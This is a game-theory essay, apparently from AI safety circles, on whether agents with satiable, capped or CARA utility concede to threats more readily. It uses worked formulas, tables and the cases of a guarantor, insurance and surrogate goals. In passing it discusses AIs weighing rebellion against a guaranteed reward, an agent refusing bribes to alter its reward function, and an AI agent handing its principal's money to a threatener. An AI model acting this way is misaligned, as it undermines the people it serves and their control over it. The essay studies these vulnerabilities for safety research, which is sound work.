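# Do satiable agents concede to threats more readily?

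## Threats, demands and preferences that can be satisfied

A satiable agent gets almost no additional utility from resources beyond some amount. It might be a person of modest wants, a state with no ambitions beyond its borders, or an artificial intelligence (AI) with a limited appetite for money and computing power. One argument is that such an agent loses almost nothing by conceding to threats, so it concedes often and attracts more threateners. An opposing argument is that a threatener can usefully take little away from an agent that needs little.

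Both arguments are claims about the same fraction, which is how much the agent would lose by conceding divided by how much it would lose if punished. Most of this section defines that fraction and explains what it means for preferences to level off.

### What a threat offers its target

In a threat, a threatener demands that a target hand over or do something, and announces a harm that will follow if the target refuses. The target concedes by meeting the demand. Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

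Bob keeps his $10,000 if Alice never threatens him, or if he refuses and she doesn't press the button. If he pays, he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing. Paying is therefore worse than one possible result of refusing and much better than the other, so Bob's choice depends on how likely he thinks Alice is to press.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg analysed this choice in a Boston lecture in March 1959, which the RAND Corporation issued as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In his model, the victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts the answer or punishes. The lecture's opening case, taken from a newspaper, was of a woman in a New York bank who passed the teller a note saying that she had acid in a glass and would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with cash. He handed over $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science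 of Extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman assigns the teller illustrative losses of 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. With those numbers, he should comply whenever he thinks the chance that she will throw the acid if he resists is above one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

Bob's critical risk takes one line to find. Let q be the chance that Alice presses the button if he refuses. Refusing is worth (1 − q) × $10,000 to him on average, and paying is worth $9,000 for certain. The two are equal when q is 10%. Above that he does better to pay, and below it he does better to refuse. For any target the rule is

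critical risk = (L − P) / (L − H)

where L is the target's utility if the threatener leaves it alone, P its utility after paying, and H its utility after the threatener inflicts the harm. The top of the fraction is the cost of paying and the bottom is the harm of punishment. A target with a low critical risk concedes readily, because even a doubtful threat is enough to move it.

Ellsberg also applied the term "critical risk" outside blackmail. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a summary of another lecture in the same series, defines the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American nuclear strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. A later background paper, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), applies the term to threats again. It says a coercer must get the risk the target perceives above the target's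 critical risk, by raising the perceived risk or lowering the critical one. In Ellsberg's account, Soviet leaders in the Cuban missile crisis could withdraw their missiles without endangering their regime or their society. The American demand on North Vietnam touched far more vital interests, so North Vietnam's critical risk seemed much higher, while the risk it perceived seemed much lower. Ellsberg was explaining a failure that was already known, and nobody measured either risk. Still, the comparison shows that two targets facing the same punishment can differ greatly in how sure of it they must be before they give way, depending on what they would lose by complying.

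### Baumann's three ratios

Baumann describes the target's position with a slightly different number, r₂, which divides the cost of paying by what the target would still lose if the harm came on top:

r₂ = (L − P) / (P − H)

For Bob, r₂ is 1,000 / 9,000, or one ninth. This ratio is the critical risk expressed as odds, so the critical risk equals r₂ / (1 + r₂). Baumann tries two other demands on Bob, and the three cases compare as follows.

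| Alice's demand | r₂ | Bob's critical risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | about 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | about 0.11 | 10% |
| $9,000 | 9 | 90% |

The other two ratios include Alice's gains and losses. Baumann's r₁ divides what Alice gains if Bob pays by what she loses if she carries out the threat, here 1,000 / 500, or 2. If Alice always presses the button after a refusal, the threat is profitable on average as long as Bob concedes more than 1 / (1 + r₁) of the time, here one time in three. If pressing cost her $5,000, r₁ would fall to 0.2 and she would need him to concede more than five times in six. The last ratio, t, divides the harm to Bob by the cost to Alice of inflicting it. It is 20 in the example. It would be 1 if the button also wiped out all of Alice's money, and Bob could then reasonably doubt that she would press it.

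Baumann guesses that extortion works well only when r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. During the Cold War, for example, each superpower could have done the other enormous harm, but demanding money under threat of a nuclear attack would have made little sense because the party making the threat had so much to lose. r₂ is below 1 exactly when the target's critical risk is below 50%. A target who meets this condition may still refuse. Bob, whose critical risk is 10%, will refuse if he thinks the chance of the button being pressed is 5%. A target's satiability acts mainly through r₂, and so through the critical risk.

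All of this assumes that the threat won't be carried out once the victim pays. In Casselman's table, the teller who complies loses 20 whatever the woman does next. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the threatener must also assure the victim that complying will avoid the pain, since the prospect of certain death "gives him no choice". If Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice will take his $1,000 and press the button anyway, paying costs him $1,900 on average, and the formula puts his critical risk at 19% instead of 10%. If he is certain that she will press it either way, he has no reason to pay. Paying may also cost more than the sum demanded if it attracts further threats, as Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

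### When more is worth less

Dollars could stand in for Bob's utility because he values each dollar equally, but they can't for most agents. Utility, in the sense that Ellsberg took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is a number attached to each outcome so that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest average number. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a single utility figure means nothing alone, but ratios of differences are meaningful. The critical risk, r₁ and r₂ are all such ratios. The ratio t is harder to justify because it compares Bob's loss with Alice's, and two people's utilities have no common unit. In the example, dollars provide one. Once Bob no longer values each dollar equally, t has no definite value without a further convention for comparing their utilities.

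Suppose an agent with no money can choose between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Taking the toss means risking the first $50 for an even chance of winning a second $50, so an agent that values the second $50 less than the first will take the certain $50. Economists say that such an agent has diminishing marginal utility. They also call it risk-averse in resources, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. In this theory, both terms mean that the curve of utility against wealth gets flatter as wealth rises.

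Satiability requires more than risk aversion. An agent that gains the same utility from every doubling of its wealth is risk-averse, but its utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune will always be worth much more to it than a small one. A satiable agent's utility does have an upper limit. It can level off in two ways, and the difference matters for threats.

Under a hard cap, utility rises with resources up to a fixed amount and then stops rising. Someone who has $10,000 and wants only a $5,000 boat has $5,000 of slack, meaning resources above the cap whose loss would not reduce their utility.

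The other shape approaches its ceiling without ever touching it. The standard example is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and α sets how fast the curve flattens. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems towards preferences of this form, takes α = 0.01 per dollar as its running example. The first $100 then supplies about 63% of all the utility the agent could ever get from money, and the first $500 supplies more than 99%. A CARA agent has no slack, since every dollar it loses costs it something, however little.

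The name comes from the fact that wealth does not affect which bets a CARA agent accepts. If its wealth changes from w to w + x, the exponential term becomes e^(−αw) × e^(−αx). The first factor is the same for every outcome of every bet on offer, so it drops out of the comparison. A CARA agent with $50 and another with $50 million therefore accept and refuse exactly the same bets if they share the same α. This is odd by human standards, and easy to forget when picturing a rich, contented agent that cannot be bothered about small sums, like the owner of the boat money. A rich CARA agent cares very little about either $100 or $200, but how much it cares about one relative to the other does not depend on its wealth.

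### Satiable, satiated and hard to bribe

An agent is satiable if its preferences can be satisfied, and satiated if it already holds about as much as it wants. A satiable agent that is poor is not yet satiated. For example, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 and $20 in hand still badly wants its next $100. The claim that an agent "has nothing to gain" is therefore true only of satiated agents.

In either case, the agent may still have something to lose. A bribe offers the target something better than it would otherwise have, while a threat offers something worse. Baumann distinguishes trade from extortion in the same way, by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what the other party would have done had it pursued its own ends. A satiated agent is already near its maximum utility, so a bribe can add very little, while a threat can remove almost all of it. For the CARA agent with $500, all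 the money in the world would add less than 0.007 to its utility, and losing everything would subtract more than 0.99. The largest possible threat to its money would therefore change its utility about 147 times as much as the largest possible bribe.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on advanced AI, uses oxygen as its example of a satiable preference. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but the same person on land does not stockpile oxygen canisters. Nobody could bribe that person with air on land, but a threat to cut off their air underwater would be very effective.

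The default is not always obvious. Suppose an agent lives on regular payments from somebody else and is warned that they will stop. The warning is a threat if the default is that payments continue as they did last month, but it is notice that a trade is ending if the default is that the two never met. Baumann concedes that the notion of a default is vague, and the vagueness is serious when an agent depends on others for its supply.

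### Agents with mixed preferences

The idea of "resource-satiable" values entered the discussion of AI through Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on the basic drives AI systems might share and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It appeals partly because a machine that can satisfy its wants with limited resources has less reason to fight for everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that many agents would be satiable. Most agents want several things, and one insatiable preference is enough to make the whole set insatiable. Somebody with enough oxygen still wants to improve the world and can always use more money to do so. Similarly, they argue, an AI with many goals would want all available resources if just one of those goals could never be fully satisfied. An AI might also want them all because it is never quite certain that it has achieved its goal and keeps using resources to raise its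 confidence, or because it wants to guard what it has against remote dangers forever.

This is hard to fault as a claim about what an agent would do with free resources, but it bears less on threats, where the strength of the leftover preference matters more than its existence. Suppose the CARA agent with α = 0.01 has Bob's $10,000 and also an insatiable preference worth one millionth of a unit of utility per dollar, so that its utility has no ceiling. Giving Alice the $1,000 she demands would lower its utility by about 0.001, and her pressing the button would lower it by about 1.01. Its critical risk is therefore about 0.1%, against 10% for Bob. The agent would accept any free resources it was offered, but it would still pay Alice if it thought the chance of her carrying out the threat was more than about 0.1%. The two further routes do not remove the ceiling. An agent that spends without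 limit to raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% always prefers more resources, as every CARA agent does, but all its remaining possible gains add up to very little, so it is satiable by the definition used here.

### More readily than whom?

The natural way to judge whether satiable agents concede more readily is to compare them with an agent like Bob, whose utility rises linearly with wealth and who has the same wealth and faces the same demand. One could also compare a satiable agent with itself before it was rich, and ask whether becoming satiated made it concede more readily. An agent could concede more readily than Bob at every level of wealth, yet no more readily when rich than when poor.

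The answer also depends on the kind of threat. Alice's button is a total-loss threat, which would leave the target with nothing. A partial-loss threat would destroy a fixed amount, say $2,000, and leave the rest. The difference matters a lot to an agent near the top of its curve, because a total loss would push it down to the steep part and a partial loss might not. Some threats don't involve losing money at all. The threat to the bank teller was to his face, and the cash he gave up belonged to the bank.

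The critical risk determines what a target does only if the target decides case by case. The target may instead follow a refusal policy, a rule chosen in advance for how often to refuse threats, regardless of what the individual case suggests. For a target that decides case by case, the question is whether an agent whose utility levels off has a lower critical risk than an agent whose utility does not, when wealth, demand and threatened loss are equal, and for which sizes of demand and loss this holds.

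## The case that satiable agents pay cheaply and often

When someone threatens to take everything a target has, a satiable agent has a lower critical risk than an agent that values every dollar equally, and the gap is very large near satiation. The argument that satiable agents are easy victims builds on this case in four steps.

1. An agent that already has about as much as it wants loses almost no utility by handing over some of it.
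2. A grave enough threat would still cost that agent a great deal, because having plenty now is no comfort if it ends up with nothing.
3. Its critical risk is therefore tiny, and it does better to pay even when it barely believes the threat.
4. Threateners know this, so they will threaten such agents more often, and with less to back the threats up.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to AIs that mainly want to score well in training and evaluations. Developers could often satisfy such an AI with very little, but for the same reason hostile people or other AIs could easily sway it. The adversaries in the essay mostly promise rewards, which works on an AI that doesn't yet have what it wants. Once it does, threats would work better than rewards, as with any satiated agent.

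### A threat to take $800

Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 has $800, and a threatener demands $100 and says the agent will lose everything if it refuses. The agent's utility is 0.9997 with $800 and 0.9991 with $700, so paying lowers its utility by about 0.0006, while punishment would lower it by about 1. Its critical risk is therefore about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. An agent with the same $800 and linear utility has a critical risk of one in eight.

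For a CARA agent with wealth w facing a demand d and a total-loss threat, the cost of paying is e^(−α(w−d)) − e^(−αw) and the harm is 1 − e^(−αw). Multiplying both by e^(αw) gives

critical risk = (e^(αd) − 1) / (e^(αw) − 1)

For a linear agent it is just d / w. With a demand of $100, the two compare as follows.

| Wealth | Linear agent | CARA agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 50% | 27% |
| $400 | 25% | 3.2% |
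| $800 | 12.5% | 0.06% |

Both agents pay more readily as they get richer, but the linear agent's critical risk halves when its wealth doubles, while the CARA agent's falls by a factor of roughly 2.7 for every extra $100. At $200 the CARA agent is a somewhat easier target than the linear agent, and at $800 its critical risk is less than 1/200 of the linear agent's.

A CARA agent's critical risk depends on its wealth here because the agent stands to lose everything it has. Faced with the same $100 demand, an agent with $400 could lose $400, while an agent with $800 could lose $800. If the threatened loss were a fixed sum, growing richer would not change the agent's critical risk, because a CARA agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on its wealth.

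A low critical risk also saves the threatener work. Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational. To overcome this, he wrote, the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up forfeits, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Some of these are hard to do. A threatener may need them to convince its victim that there is a one-in-eight chance it will carry out the threat, but a letter might be enough if thechance only has to be one in 1,700.

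### How much it would pay

The $100 demand makes the problem look smaller than it is, because a threatener can ask for more. Setting the chance of punishment q equal to the critical risk and solving for the demand gives the most that a CARA agent would pay:

largest acceptable demand = (1/α) × ln(1 + q(e^(αw) − 1))

The linear agent would pay at most q × w, which is $100 with $10,000 at stake and a 1% chance of punishment. The CARA agent would pay about $9,540.

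The CARA agent would pay this much because the remaining $460 gives it 99% of the utility it could ever get from money. Refusing gives it a 99% chance of keeping $10,000, which it values no more than a certain $460. The amount it insists on keeping hardly depends on how much it starts with. If it had $10 million and faced the same 1% chance of losing everything, it would hand over all but the same $460.

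Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives an example with the same structure, in which an AI called Alex would not give up a guaranteed reward for anything carrying more than a 1% chance of no reward at all. The essay presents this as a benefit, since Alex would not risk its reward on a rebellion unless it was very sure of winning. But Alex would also hand over anything it had beyond that reward if refusing carried more than about a 1% chance of losing everything.

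The gap between the two kinds of agent depends heavily on how doubtful the threat is. The next table gives the largest demand each would meet with $10,000 at stake. The last column is for an agent whose utility rises linearly up to a hard cap at $5,000.

| Chance of punishment | Linear agent | CARA agent | Hard cap at $5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $10 | $9,309 | $5,005 |
| 1% | $100 | $9,540 | $5,050 |
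| 10% | $1,000 | $9,770 | $5,500 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $9,931 | $7,500 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If punishment is certain, all three would pay up to everything they have, so a threatener with a perfectly credible threat gains nothing by seeking out satiable victims. Threateners with weak threats do gain. Suppose Alice would press her button after only one refusal in a hundred, and everyone knows it. Pressing costs her $500, so a refusal costs her $5 on average. She could get at most $100 from a linear agent with $10,000, but up to $9,540 from the CARA agent. This is the best support for the claim that satiable agents would attract more threats, because presumably many more people could pose a 1% risk than a 90% one.

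### Payment out of slack

Under a hard cap, the first step of the argument holds exactly. The boat owner has $10,000, of which $5,000 is slack. Giving up slack doesn't make the owner worse off, so the critical risk is zero for any demand up to $5,000. The owner will therefore hand over all the slack in response to any threat that might leave them with less than $5,000, however unlikely they think it is that the threatener will follow through.

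A commenter on *Change utility, reduce extortion*, a post about protecting a well-meaning AI from a hostile one, similarly argues that a target has little reason to refuse a demand for action if the action itself doesn't go against the target's utility function. Such a demand could still be large by others' standards.

If the boat owner is exactly indifferent to giving the $5,000 away, a polite request might work as well as a threat, and somebody else's request might get the money first. In practice, though, almost any other use for the money would end that indifference. Suppose the boat is worth 1 unit of utility and each dollar is also worth a millionth of a unit for other purposes. The owner then loses 0.005 units by giving up the slack and 1.01 units by losing everything. The critical risk is about 0.5%, which is still very low, but the threat has to be at least slightly believable.

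### How much of this is due to satiability?

Only the first step comes from satiability, and it also requires the agent to be already satiated. In the first table, the agents with $200 and $800 have the same preferences, but the one with $200 would refuse the $100 demand at a 20% risk of ruin.

The second step is that a threatener can give any target a low critical risk, even one that can never have enough, by choosing a threat that is grave enough compared with the demand. For example, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on building AI agents that accept correction, simulates an agent that builds cars and gets a fixed reward for each one, with no limit. A character called the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra cars if it will alter part of its own reward function. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. When the paper's design added a penalty of 10,000 for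 any change to the reward function, the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

The penalty made the agent about a thousand times harder to bribe, but according to the paper, a very high penalty makes some attacks easier. An attacker could threaten to modify the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars, and would get them even if the threat was not very credible. Before it switches to electric cars, this agent values petrol cars at 2 each, so it would lose about 4 by handing over two and at least 10,000 if punished. The agent isn't satiable, yet its critical risk is at most about 0.04%, lower than that of the CARA agent with $800.

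Ordinary risk aversion also partly explains why satiable agents pay so readily. Each extra dollar adds less utility for a risk-averse agent, so the dollars it would hand over are worth less to it than the average dollar it holds. Its critical risk is therefore lower than a linear agent's when both face a total-loss threat. For example, an agent that gains the same utility from every doubling of its wealth has no upper limit on its utility. If it holds $800 and a threatener might leave it with $1, it would pay $100 at any risk above 2%, while a linear agent would pay only above about 12.5%. For a satiable agent, the utility lost by paying shrinks towards zero as the agent gets richer, while the utility lost by losing everything stays close to 1. Satiability therefore makes the effect much stronger, but it isn't the only cause.

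A defender of the argument can reply that the threatener picks the threat. If satiable agents are very vulnerable to total loss, threateners will threaten total loss. They could also threaten something other than money. An agent can have all the money it wants and still care a great deal about its safety, and the flat part of its utility curve for money doesn't protect it against threats to that safety.

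The threatened outcome could also be worse than total loss. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, with CARA utility over the number of blue minus the number of red. This score can fall below zero, where utility drops exponentially. Such an AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If its score were 800 and somebody threatened to lower it to −2,000, it would accept a score of zero to avoid the threat if the chance of the threat being carried out were above about one in 485 million.

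One remedy for extreme cases like this is to flatten the curve at the bottom too. *Change utility, reduce extortion* proposes choosing a level of utility so low that only deliberate malice would bring the world below it, and making the AI indifferent to anything worse. An extorter then gains no leverage by threatening to go further. With a floor at zero, the paperclip AI would be no worse off at −2,000 than at zero, so the one-in-485-million figure would no longer apply. But the $800 example would not change, because its worst outcome is already zero.

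Threateners are also not entirely free to choose their threats. Baumann points out in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that a larger threat usually takes more resources to carry out, which reduces the threatener's potential gain relative to its potential loss. He therefore doubts that threateners would always make their threats as big as possible. Many could not credibly threaten total loss anyway. A threatener who can destroy only part of what a rich, satiated agent owns is in a much weaker position, and the argument gives no general reason to expect that agent to give in.

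### Whether paying buys anything

The third step infers from a tiny critical risk that the agent will pay even when a threat is barely credible. As Schelling noted, this also requires that paying reduces the danger. For the agent with $800, paying $100 is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of ruin by at least about 0.06 percentage points. Paying a stranger might not achieve even that small reduction. If the agent puts the chance of ruin at 0.1% when it refuses and 0.08% when it pays, it should refuse, because paying lowers the risk by only 0.02 points, even though 0.1% is above its critical risk.

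Tiny thresholds are also hard to apply in practice. A CARA agent with $10,000 has a critical risk below one in 10^42 for a $100 demand. No real agent can estimate probabilities that finely, so its response to very improbable threats would depend on how it rounds them. An agent that treats anything below one in a million as zero would ignore many threats that it should buy off under the formula. At a 1% risk, this rounding wouldn't apply, and the agent would still pay $9,540.

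### What threateners know and want

A threatener who cannot tell satiable agents from others has no reason to single them out. Human preferences are hard to discern, but an AI's may not be. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that companies could ask for risk aversion in their model specs, the documents that describe how they want their AIs to behave. If a company publishes its spec, potential threateners can read it.

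To profit from a threat, the threatener must also want something the target has. Satiability lowers the value of money to the target but not to the threatener, which is why the $9,540 is such a good bargain for Alice. In a contrasting case from Baumann, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would annul it and erase his memory of it. Bob might dread the button, but Alice can't profit from threatening him because he has nothing she wants.

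A designer could also target the first step directly by making the agent averse to conceding. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an artificial general intelligence could become a poor target for blackmail by publicly changing its utility function so that giving in greatly reduces its utility. For the agent with $800, a utility penalty of about 0.124 for conceding would raise its critical risk from 0.06% to 12.5%, the same as the linear agent's. According to the paper, the difficulty is writing this aversion so that the agent never wants to give in to blackmail but is still willing to pay some of its enemies to become allies.

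### Who bears the cost

If a satiable agent does pay readily, that isn't obviously a fault. The boat owner gives up an unneeded $5,000 and keeps the boat. If Bob refuses Alice and she presses the button, $10,500 is lost and nobody gains anything. When a target's payment matters to nobody, paying is better than running even a small risk of disaster.

But the payment matters to other people if it makes the threatener stronger. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that a malicious agent might become more powerful through the resources it extorts. That could harm the threatener's next victim, though not the boat owner.

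The problem is more direct when the agent acts for somebody else. Ellsberg's bank teller paid with the bank's money. Most people would say he was right, but the example shows that the person who decides and the one who pays can stand to lose very different amounts. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a threat to an AI agent that makes decisions for its principal, Bob. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market.

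Now suppose that a satiable agent expects $800 in pay and manages $1 million of Bob's money. Alice demands the million and threatens to destroy the agent's pay. If the agent cares only about its own pay, handing over the million doesn't lower its utility, so its critical risk is zero. This results more from its indifference to Bob's money than from its satiability. A linear agent with the same indifference would also hand over the million.

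Bob can change this by making the agent's pay depend on how it treats his money. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares risk-averse AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own wealth but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. If Bob would discover the transfer 30% of the time and then cancel all the agent's pay, conceding carries a 30% chance of total loss, so the agent's critical risk rises from zero to 30%. The shape of its utility curve then makes no difference, because Bob and Alice would inflict the same loss and the agent chooses the smaller chance of it. A satiable agent can therefore be trusted with its principal's money under threats to its own pay only if the principal can watch it more closely than the threatener can.

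Surrogate goals protect the principal in a different way. The principal gives the agent an additional goal, such as preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and makes the agent care about this exactly as much as about preventing her from spending $100 on negative advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she follows through, the principal is unharmed. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models responded to these substitute threats as they did to the original ones. Fine-tuning worked about as well as a three-step procedure in which the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds to that in a fresh context. Both worked much better than instructing the model to treat the two kinds of threat alike.

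The method is designed to leave the agent as likely to give in as before, so it helps only when the agent refuses. If the agent nearly always gives in, the method seldom helps, and Bob still loses whatever the agent hands over.

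## The case that a threatener can take little from a satiable agent

A threatener has the most leverage over a satiable agent when it can take everything the agent has, but few threateners can do that. Lesser threats may give them almost no leverage over an agent that needs little, and such an agent can also prepare for the worst threats. Four separate arguments support this. An agent with plenty hardly notices losing some of it. It has no vast future gains that a threatener could block. Guarding, duplicating or insuring the little it needs takes few resources. And because it has less reason to amass wealth, it may own less that a threatener would want.

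### Losing part of an ample holding

Suppose an agent has $1,200 but needs only $1,000 and has no use for the rest. Alice threatens to destroy $150 of its money. If she does, the agent will still have $1,050, so the loss won't harm it. The same is true of any threat to destroy $200 or less.

A CARA agent has no slack, but the result is nearly the same. If α = 0.01 and the agent holds $1,200, losing $150 lowers its utility by about 0.00002, while losing everything would lower it by about 1. A linear agent with $1,200 would lose an eighth of its utility if it lost $150.

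This matters most when Alice wants something other than money. Suppose she wants the agent to sign a false statement about a rival, and signing is as bad for the agent as losing 1% of the utility it gets from everything it owns. The linear agent would sign if it thought the chance of losing the $150 was above 8%. The CARA agent would refuse even if it were certain to lose the $150, because signing would be more than 400 times as bad for it as losing the money.

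The protection is much weaker if Alice asks for money, because the agent would pay her out of the same surplus that makes the loss unimportant.

### No vast gains to block

A threatener can also threaten what a target expects to gain. Suppose a linear agent owns $500, expects to make $1 million, and minds signing the false statement as much as losing $5. It would sign to avoid even a one-in-200,000 chance that Alice would ruin its prospects, so its ambition makes it very easy to coerce.

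A CARA agent with $500 and the same prospects would lose less than 0.7% of its utility if Alice blocked every future gain. If signing would reduce its utility by 1%, it will refuse even if it is certain that she will carry out the threat.

But an agent that expects no large gains may still depend on future income. *Risk-Averse AIs* defines an agent's wealth as its net worth plus the present value of the payments it expects. By this definition, an agent with $20 in the bank and expected payments worth $480 is as satiated as one with $500 in cash. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments come to about 13 cents a day. If somebody cut them off, the agent would have $20 left and lose about 82% of its utility. The argument about future gains therefore applies only to agents that already hold what they need.

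### Guards and duplicates

Dividing up its resources can protect a satiable agent but not a linear one. Suppose an agent wants $1,000 and no more, and keeps $1,000 in each of three places. If thieves have an independent 10% chance of emptying each place, the agent ends up with nothing only one time in 1,000. A linear agent with $3,000 would lose $300 on average however it divided the money.

A threatener would try to hit all three stores at once, so the chances wouldn't be independent. But the threatener would still have to find and reach all three, and threatening only one would give the agent no reason to concede.

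Ransomware gives some evidence about how well duplicates work in practice. The attackers encrypt an organisation's files and demand money for the key, so a backup is a duplicate of what they have taken away. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered such an attack in the previous year. Everywan's *Restoring is not recovering* (2026) reports from the survey that 66% of organisations restored encrypted data from backups and 48% paid the ransom. If both figures describe the same group, at least 14% did both.

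One likely reason is that attackers now usually steal the data too and threaten to leak it, which a backup can't prevent. Recovery was also expensive, costing an average of $1.7 million on top of any ransom. These organisations weren't satiable agents, so the figures are evidence only about whether copies remove a threatener's leverage, and copies seem to remove some of it.

Some preferences that take few resources to satisfy are still hard to protect. Redwood Research classifies an AI's preferences as hard to satisfy if they concern things that others can influence from far away, because developers have little control over distant events. An AI that wants one small object to survive on another continent needs very few resources, but a threatener may be able to reach the object more easily than anyone who would protect it.

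### A guarantor for the agent with $800

Insurance makes up for a loss instead of preventing it. The CARA agent from the earlier example has $800, faces a demand for $100 under threat of losing everything, and has a critical risk of about 0.06%. Suppose a guarantor promises to restore it to $500 if it refuses and the threatener takes everything.

The promise doesn't change the cost of paying, which is still about 0.00058. But punishment now leaves the agent with $500 instead of nothing, so the harm falls from about 1 to 0.0064. The critical risk is 0.00058 / 0.0064, or 9%. For a guarantee that restores the agent to g dollars, the general formula is

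critical risk = (e^(αd) − 1) / (e^(α(w − g)) − 1)

where w is the agent's wealth and d the demand. The linear agent's critical risk is d / (w − g).

| Guaranteed wealth | CARA agent | Linear agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.06% | 12.5% |
| $300 | 1.2% | 20% |
| $500 | 9% | 33% |
| $600 | 27% | 50% |
| $700 | 100% | 100% |

A guarantee of $700 ends the threatener's leverage, because the agent would be left with $700 if it paid. A guarantee of $500 multiplies the satiable CARA agent's critical risk by about 156 and the linear agent's by less than three. But the CARA agent is still easier to threaten. The linear agent has a critical risk of 12.5% even without a guarantor, and the CARA agent would need a guarantee of about $531 to match that.

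These figures assume that the agent fully trusts the guarantor. If the satiable agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the guarantor won't pay, its critical risk is 3.5% instead of 9%, and at a 10% chance it is only about 0.5%. The same 10% doubt lowers the linear agent's critical risk much less, from 33% to 29%. Satiable agents get the most from a guarantee, but they need it to be extremely reliable, because a small chance of ending up with nothing outweighs almost everything else for them.

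Help also has to come quickly, since a full tank tomorrow is no use to a diver who has no air now. If the agent's utility is an average over its remaining life, spending 1% of that life with nothing is as bad as a 1% chance of default, so it also lowers the critical risk to 3.5%. Delays after real attacks can be long, and the retailer Marks and Spencer had still not restored its online shop seven weeks after a ransomware attack in 2025.

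The guarantor must also be out of the threatener's reach. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that two potential targets could pledge to help each other, but the pledge does little good if one threatener can ruin both. A threatener might also frighten the guarantor into backing out, or come back for the $500 once the guarantor has paid it.

The guarantee's effect also depends on whether it covers the harm from refusing or the payment to the threatener. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models a firm whose insurer pays one sum if the firm refuses a ransom and another if it pays. The most the firm will pay is the harm it would suffer by refusing, minus its cover for that harm, plus its cover for ransoms. Suppose the harm is $800,000. A policy that pays $500,000 after a refusal lowers the firm's limit to $300,000. If the policy also contributes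 $200,000 to any ransom, the limit rises to $500,000. For the agent with $800, a guarantor that refunded the $100 would defeat the guarantee's purpose, because paying would then be free and the critical risk would be zero.

The guarantee is most useful if the threatener knows about it. When attackers in the model can read the policy, the insurer covers the whole harm of refusing but covers ransoms only up to what the attackers could earn by selling the stolen data, so they can't profitably demand more. When attackers can't read the policy, they base their demands on the cover they expect, and higher ransoms can persist. If firms are also very short of cash, insurance can leave them worse off than if it didn't exist, because it lets them pay ransoms they otherwise couldn't. Perdikakis assumes that harm always follows a refusal and never follows payment, so the model shows how insurance changes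 the ransom but doesn't cover how it changes the response to a doubtful threat.

### Outcomes worse than having nothing

A ceiling on utility limits only what an agent can gain, so limiting what it can lose also requires a floor. The CARA function has a ceiling of 1 but no floor, because e^(−αw) grows without limit as w falls below zero.

Suppose a threatener could leave the agent with $800 owing $500, rather than only take what it has. The satiable agent's utility would fall to about −147, and its critical risk for the $100 demand would drop from one in 1,700 to about one in 257,000. The linear agent's critical risk would drop from 12.5% to 7.7%. If utility could not fall below zero, the debt would make no difference.

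A guarantor can provide a floor by promising a level of wealth instead of a fixed sum. If it promises to bring the agent up to $500 however much the agent owes, the critical risk is 9% even when the threat includes debt. If it promises only to pay $500, the indebted agent only gets back to zero, and its critical risk is 0.06% again.

Partial help can remove most of an agent's lost utility and still leave a large loss. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a case in which its paperclip AI, which likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, faces 2,000 red ones but can use its pay to make 394 blue ones. Those blue paperclips would remove about 98% of the lost utility. The remaining 2% is still more than nine million units, whereas all the blue paperclips in the world would be worth only one unit.

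The lack of a floor barely weakens the arguments about partial losses and blocked gains, which concern threats that leave the agent with plenty. But it seriously weakens the argument that a satiable agent's needs are cheap to insure. Someone might be able to guarantee the agent's modest needs for $500 but not protect it from something much worse than poverty. Owning little doesn't help either, since the agent then has less to lose before it falls below zero.

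### Harms that payment cannot repair

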